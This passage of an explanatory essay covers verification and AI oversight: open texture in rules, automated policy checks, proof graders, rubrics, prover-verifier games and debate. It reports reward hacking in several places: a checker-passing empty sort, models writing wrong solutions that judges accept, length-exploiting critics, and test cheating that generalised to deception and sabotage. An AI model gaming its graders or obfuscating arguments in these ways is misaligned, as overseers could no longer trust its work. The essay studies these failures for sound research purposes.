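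A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, was almost as precise and approved far more often. It approved 671 times, and 622 of those approvals (92.7 percent) were right. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval is much worse than an unnecessary referral to a person. About one in 18 of the more precise system's approvals was still wrong.

These figures come from uncorrected rules. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of manual correction raised the share of right answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 percent, and none of its 20 approvals was wrong. The test was small, and the people correcting the rules had already used about two-thirds of its questions. They also had to resolve ambiguities. According to the policy, for example, a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it isn't clear whether this includes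 passengers who took the delayed flight.

AWS employs nearly all the researchers and charges for every check, so it has an interest in how these results look. It promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99 percent figure in a June 2026 announcement. In the researchers' test, the service's overall accuracy was 42.4 percent.

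AWS's technical documentation is more careful. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service's approval covers only what its rules have variables for. If no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note".

### No vehicles in the park

Some rules are hard to formalize because of a single word. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. However carefully people choose a general word, its meaning won't settle every case, and Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture.

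A prover is little help if the dispute is about a scooter:

```
variable (Thing : Type) (Vehicle Banned : Thing → Prop)

example (s : Thing) (rule : ∀ x, Banned x ↔ Vehicle x)
    (h : Vehicle s) : Banned s := (rule s).mpr h
example (s : Thing) (rule : ∀ x, Banned x ↔ Vehicle x)
    (h : ¬ Vehicle s) : ¬ Banned s := fun b => h ((rule s).mp b)
```

Lean accepts both proofs. The park keeper assumes that the scooter is a vehicle, the rider assumes that it isn't, and each reaches the conclusion they want in one valid step.

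The council could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. This would ban a motorized scooter, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same year, asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by almost any definition, yet banning it may not serve the purpose of the rule. More definitions reduce the number of unclear cases, but each new definition uses words that also have an open texture.

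Automatic tests can also miss translation errors of this kind. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, tests a method on two Texas codes, one on transportation and one on parks and wildlife. The method translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error. But if a model wrongly takes "vehicle" to include bicycles every time, the two versions will match and the check will miss the error.

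Developers of systems that apply written rules often leave out vague terms. The contract-execution system in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) handles arithmetic and lookups but not standards such as "reasonable care". *interwhen* (2026), which generates checkers from written policies, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that makes checking harder. A company could replace this with "respond within four hours", which a program can check, but an agent that took three hours to answer an emergency would then comply even if it could have answered sooner.

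Unlike a prover, a court can settle a disputed premise. Once a court with authority over the park rules that scooters are vehicles, lawyers can cite that ruling as a premise, and later arguments about scooters become much easier to certify. But someone still has to make the ruling, and the next case may involve something it doesn't cover, such as a skateboard.

### What can be checked in history and criticism

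Historians and critics make many claims that anyone can check against a source. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a scanned book, and a catalogue shows when the book was published. A person usually has to judge whether the source supports a claim, but needs to read only the relevant page. For example, in his *Confessions*, Rousseau attributes the remark that people without bread should eat cake to an unnamed "great princess". The remark is popularly attributed to Marie Antoinette, but she was a child in Vienna when Rousseau wrote that part in the 1760s.

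Checks like these can have large consequences. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine, a document that supposedly gave the popes power over the western Roman Empire, was a forgery. Among other evidence, he noted that the document mentions satraps, a title Roman officials did not have in Constantine's time.

Other claims require judgement. A historian can check that Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. But whether the shooting caused the First World War, or only set off a war that was coming anyway, depends on what would have happened without it, which no archive records. Historians also have to weigh how much the shooting mattered compared with the great powers' alliances, and decide how harshly to judge the ministers who let the crisis grow.

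Models have made many checkable errors. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55 percent of the works cited by GPT-3.5, and 18 percent of those cited by GPT-4, did not exist. In 2024 Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. For 17 to 33 percent of questions, depending on the tool, the answer was false or cited a source that didn't support it. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues reported that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30 percent of its individual medical statements.

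Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026. The order of difficulty has probably not changed. A program can catch an invented book by searching a catalogue, but somebody has to read a real book to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

### Two essays on *Paradise Lost*

Suppose two critics write about Milton's *Paradise Lost*, an epic on Satan's rebellion and the fall of Adam and Eve. One argues that the poem sides with Satan. She quotes his line "Better to reign in Hell, than serve in Heav'n" and describes his courage in rallying his defeated army. Her main premise is that a poem sides with the character it leads its readers to admire most. The other argues that the poem condemns Satan. He cites the narrator's aim to "justify the ways of God to men" and the scene in which Satan returns in triumph and hears only hissing.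 His main premise is that a poem sides with its narrator.

One critic argues that a poem sides with Satan, and another argues that it condemns him. A checker confirms every quotation in their essays, and a prover confirms that each conclusion follows from its essay's premises. Since a poem can't do both, the prover can also certify that at least one premise in the two essays is false, but it can't determine which. A careful judge might point out that both critics chose convenient passages and ask each to respond to the other's quotations. This would improve both essays, but each critic could explain the new passages by the same premise as before.

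The argument that no certificate can choose between them goes as follows:

1. Both essays pass the same checks of quotations and inferences, so a certificate in favour of one must rely on something else.
2. The critics disagree about what determines whose side a poem takes, so the certificate needs a premise about that.
3. If the certificate simply assumes such a premise, one of the critics will reject it.
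4. If it derives the premise from a more general one about how to read poems, that critic can reject the more general one.
5. No procedure that both critics accept determines where this should end.
6. Every certificate that favours one essay therefore relies on a premise that the other critic is free to reject.

The fifth step is an empirical claim about critics, and it may be false in particular cases. For example, both critics might accept that a poem can't side with a character whom all its first readers took to be the villain. Evidence about those readers could then settle the dispute. But if one critic rejects that principle too, the evidence won't settle it.

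The best reply is that every certificate depends on premises that somebody could reject. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on Lean's axioms, and a mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice can reject a proof that uses it. Nobody concludes from this that mathematics has no certificates. Critics could likewise state their premises, or adopt a particular school's conventions, and certify that the poem condemns Satan if those are accepted. A reader who accepts them would have good reason to accept the conclusion.

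This reply is right about what such a certificate can establish, but it concedes the argument's conclusion. Most mathematicians who ask about Fermat's theorem want an answer based on the usual axioms, but the two critics disagree about which conventions to use, so a certificate based on one set answers a question neither of them asked. The conventions would also contain words like "admire", so somebody would still have to judge whether a passage leads readers to admire Satan. This difficulty did not arise for Theoria's nine certified answers in the humanities because each question had a short answer in an answer key.

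Relative certificates are more useful in law than in literary criticism, because legal institutions can make one set of premises binding. No institution has that authority over how people read Milton, and few critics would want one to. If a legislature has defined "vehicle" and the courts have ruled on scooters, a proof from those premises can establish what the law requires of a rider, even one who thinks the courts were wrong.

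## Training and overseeing models with checkers and with judges

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, the score can record whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the model gets a reward only if Lean accepts the whole proof, so a proof with one invalid step gets none.

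The model writes several proofs of each statement, and training compares each proof's reward with the group's average. If one proof in eight passes, training favours it over the other seven. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so, like a self-proving model, it has to succeed sometimes. It therefore needs many statements that it can prove.

### AlphaProof

People had written too little mathematics in Lean to provide that supply. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind got around this for AlphaProof by using a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, and each one that Lean accepted reinforced the model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of formal training problems at 80 million.

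Even mistranslated problems are useful for this purpose. If the translator turns a true statement into a false one, a disproof is still a valid example of reasoning in Lean. A faithful translation matters when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problems that it generated. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours. Together with a geometry solution from another system, its solutions earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

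Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two newer provers that solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

A model trained this way learns to satisfy the checker, even where the specification has a gap. Suppose a model is learning to write sorting routines, and the checker tests only that the output is in order. The model writes a real sorting routine in 90 percent of its attempts, and 60 percent of those pass. In the other 10 percent it writes a routine that, like badSort, returns the empty list and always passes. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Real routines earn 0.6 on average and the empty list earns 1, so training makes the empty list more common. An exploit for a kernel bug would also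 earn the full reward.

### Models that grade written proofs

Many tasks have no checker, so developers use a judge, usually another model. For mathematics in ordinary language, developers often compromise by comparing only the final answer with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs by others even when the flaws are obvious.

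The researchers therefore trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The grader lists the flaws in a proof and predicts the expert's score, and its reward increases as the prediction gets closer to that score. But a grader could get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, a second model checks whether the listed flaws exist, and the researchers multiply the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

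Next, the researchers used the grader to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof's grade counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If the proof is worthless, the model can get 0.24 by reporting that, but it gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This rewards honesty as long as the grader is right. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, a model that claims perfection can get the full reward, while one that reports the flaw and scores its proof 0 gets only 0.76. The training therefore teaches the model to report the flaws that the grader can find.

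The method worked very well on contest problems. Experts gave the model's proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, which started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, each graded 64 times.

Other graders have been much less reliable. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had three of that year's strongest models solve recent Olympiad-level problems, and experts assessed 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The experts marked 780 steps wrong, including steps that built on earlier mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98 percent of the right steps but caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88 percent of the right steps and caught about 79 percent of the wrong ones. Another grader passed a step that claimed two polynomials were identical after showing only that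 they agree at one point, as x² and x do at x = 1. Today's best models probably catch more errors, but a training run may need so many gradings that a developer can't afford to use the best model for all of them.

Grading a proof several times helps only if the grader can detect the proof's flaws and the verdicts are combined sensibly. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick gradings was hardly better than a single one, while letting the grader reason for longer helped a lot. Shao and colleagues instead looked for flaws that a second model confirmed, even if most gradings had missed them. If each grading has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, a majority of 64 gradings will almost never find it, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one will.

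### Rubrics in medicine, law and writing

Outside mathematics, developers often break a judge's task into a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, released in 2025, uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, and a model decides which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking when the pain began. An answer that does only the first would get 5 out of 8, and a developer can use that fraction as a reward.

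In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported that training on rubric criteria led to better medical answers than training on a single overall score. They measured this partly with HealthBench, which also uses a model to grade answers against a rubric.

Some criteria need little judgement. One criterion for a legal memo might be whether it names the deadline for filing a claim, which a judge can check by finding the date on the page. A criterion for short stories might be whether the narrator has a distinctive voice, which is about as hard to judge as the story itself. But precise criteria are easier to exploit. A memo that lists every deadline in the statute includes the right one, but is no use to the client. A rubric can subtract points for this, but only if its writers think of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026)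 points out that rubrics also require work from human experts, which automatic judges were supposed to save.

### Training hard against a judge

A judge that is usually right can become much less reliable once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The solutions improved at first, but later the share of right answers fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

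*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges without special training were also easy to exploit on grade-school mathematics. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so filtering out strange phrases would not have removed them.

### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its solutions harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work. Late in training, many solutions with correct answers were unintelligible.

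A prover–verifier game trains the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. The prover must sometimes write a correct solution that the verifier accepts (the helpful role) and sometimes a convincing wrong one (the sneaky role). Suppose Ana buys three boxes of 12 eggs and breaks four eggs, and the question is how many remain. The helpful prover writes 3 × 12 − 4 = 32. The sneaky prover might write 3 × (12 − 4) = 24, which is correct arithmetic for a different question. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution before the next round.

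Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could be any function, the game would reach equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right and convincing and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Real training has no such guarantee, but over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

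The researchers also trained new provers solely to fool the finished verifiers. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be fooled until the fourth round. With about a hundredth, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps, though a longer or cleverer one might have.

The readable solutions were less often right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy in that experiment at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for training on answers alone. Kim and Lee propose training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their test with small models, the solver was right on 57.0 percent of problems and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9 percent. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions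 easier to check. Both methods need an answer key during training, so they don't solve the problem for tasks without one.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. Suppose one model claims to know the total of a million entries in a ledger, and another says the total is wrong. The first model has to state a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second model picks that half for the next round. After 20 rounds only one entry is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of a million.

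In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI and proved a general version of this result. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to read very few bits of the debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

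The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the last step and that the honest debater can always find the false claim. The second assumption can fail even when the honest debater knows the right answer. Lucas, for example, knew that 2^67 − 1 was composite but not what its factors were. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because 193,707,721 is the only factor there. Lucas would have to say which one, but without the calculations that took Cole three years of Sundays, he could only guess. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

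*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Lucas doesn't have to find the false claim. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and his opponent has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. Lucas can give every range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. An opponent who doesn't know where the factor is can't improve on these estimates. But across a thousand ranges they imply one factor on average, so they don't support the claim that the number is prime, and Lucas wins.

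An honest debater who used the same argument about a real prime would lose, because a tiny doubt about each of a thousand claims is enough to undo the conclusion. The new rules protect an honest debater only if there is a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the estimates change slightly. For a prime, Pratt's certificate might be stable, since it has few steps and the judge can check each one. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so the proof of its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

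Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate prevents the decline they had seen. They had the same model also play a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns whatever share of the votes the solver loses. With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent for training on the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer than it did without the critic. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

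The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers add restrictions like this.

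Debate can also help a judge without any training. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming tasks and visual puzzles. In three of five pairs, adding a critic made the judges clearly more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognizing right answers and the judges summarized the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on debate, a developer can test whether the critic recognizes right answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the criticism.

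The evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. It started below 50 percent partly because about half of the participants held a mistaken belief about the topic. People who heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, did not improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

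### Is checking easier than solving?

Most of these methods rest on the hope that overseers can keep up with stronger solvers because checking an answer is easier than finding one. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it.
2. An overseer who is able to check an answer will check it and act on the result.
3. A more capable solver is no better at getting wrong answers past the check.
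4. Overseers can therefore reliably supervise solvers that are much more capable than they are.

The first premise, that checking an answer is easier than finding one, is not true of all questions. Nobody knows a short certificate that a travelling salesman's tour is the shortest possible, and judging whether a novel is good may take as much taste as writing one. Defenders can reply that the premise is true often enough to be useful, and that the solver can make checking easier by supplying a certificate or taking part in a debate. They can also cite Pandit and colleagues, who had three models each grade their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps that a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had got right. This is weaker support than it seems, because a grader guessing at random would grade about half the steps correctly, while random guessing would rarely produce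 a correct step in a proof.

The second premise can fail even when the check is easy. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve open-weight models logical formulas to satisfy and a proposed assignment of true and false that violated at least one condition. Anyone can test such an assignment by going through the conditions one at a time, but the models adopted it in 93 to 100 percent of trials. When asked only to check these assignments and allowed to work through the conditions, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90 to 100 percent of them. Qwen3-32B rejected every bad assignment when checking, even though it adopted every one when solving.

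A developer can fix this failure by having a program test each assignment and block the bad ones, whatever the model decides. This works only if a program can run the check. If the overseer is a model reading prose, a developer can instruct it to verify each claim but can't be sure that it does. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges verified much less once a critic joined the discussion.

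The third premise is true by definition for a sound checker, apart from bugs, but for a judge it depends on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues' model became better at getting wrong answers accepted as it trained against the judge alone. Defenders of debate answer that competition can make the solvers' ability help the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that more skilled debaters made human judges more accurate, while more skilled advisers arguing alone made them less accurate. But the debaters in that study may have missed the best dishonest strategies, which a model under heavy training might find.

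Adding more judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Carro and colleagues had several similar AI judges discuss a case, outnumbered judges switched to the majority view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse groups, the opposite happened.

The argument therefore works for questions that have a sound checker, if the overseer always runs the checker. For other questions, how much stronger the solver can safely be than the judge depends on the particular judge, and developers have to measure this limit again whenever the solver or the judge changes.

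### Do skill and honesty carry over?

The lack of certificates for other tasks would matter less if training on checkable tasks also made models better and more honest at them, but the evidence so far is mixed. Shao and colleagues describe models that learned to get right answers but did not reliably learn to write valid proofs, a closely related skill. More encouragingly, Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions a small verifier could check more easily were also easier for people to check. But the people and the verifier were checking solutions to the same kind of grade-school problem, so this is not evidence about essays or medical advice.

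Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on the automatic tests in its programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The behavior that carries over to other settings may thus depend on how the model interprets its training as well as on which answers earn a reward. The reverse experiment would reward a model for admitting flaws in its proofs, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, and then test whether it also admits uncertainty about a diagnosis. Shao and colleagues tested their model only on mathematics.

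Training seems to favour checkable questions. Elasky and colleagues note that models rival the best humans where programs can verify the results, but lag behind in areas such as creative writing and experimental design. This doesn't prove that the lack of checkers is the cause, since progress in those areas is also harder to measure. But a developer who can get millions of reliable rewards from Lean, and only a few thousand expensive ones from novelists, has an obvious reason to train more on Lean. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) warns that as tasks get more complex, it becomes harder to find automatic rewards covering everything that matters. A model trained on incomplete rewards may improve only at the parts of a task that they measure.

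Research on judges has the same bias. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, Elasky and colleagues used programs and puzzles, and Carro and colleagues used factual statements, because researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether a judge was fooled. They could not run the same experiment on the two essays about *Paradise Lost*, because without an answer key they could not tell whether the debate had brought the judge closer to the truth or only changed the judge's mind.
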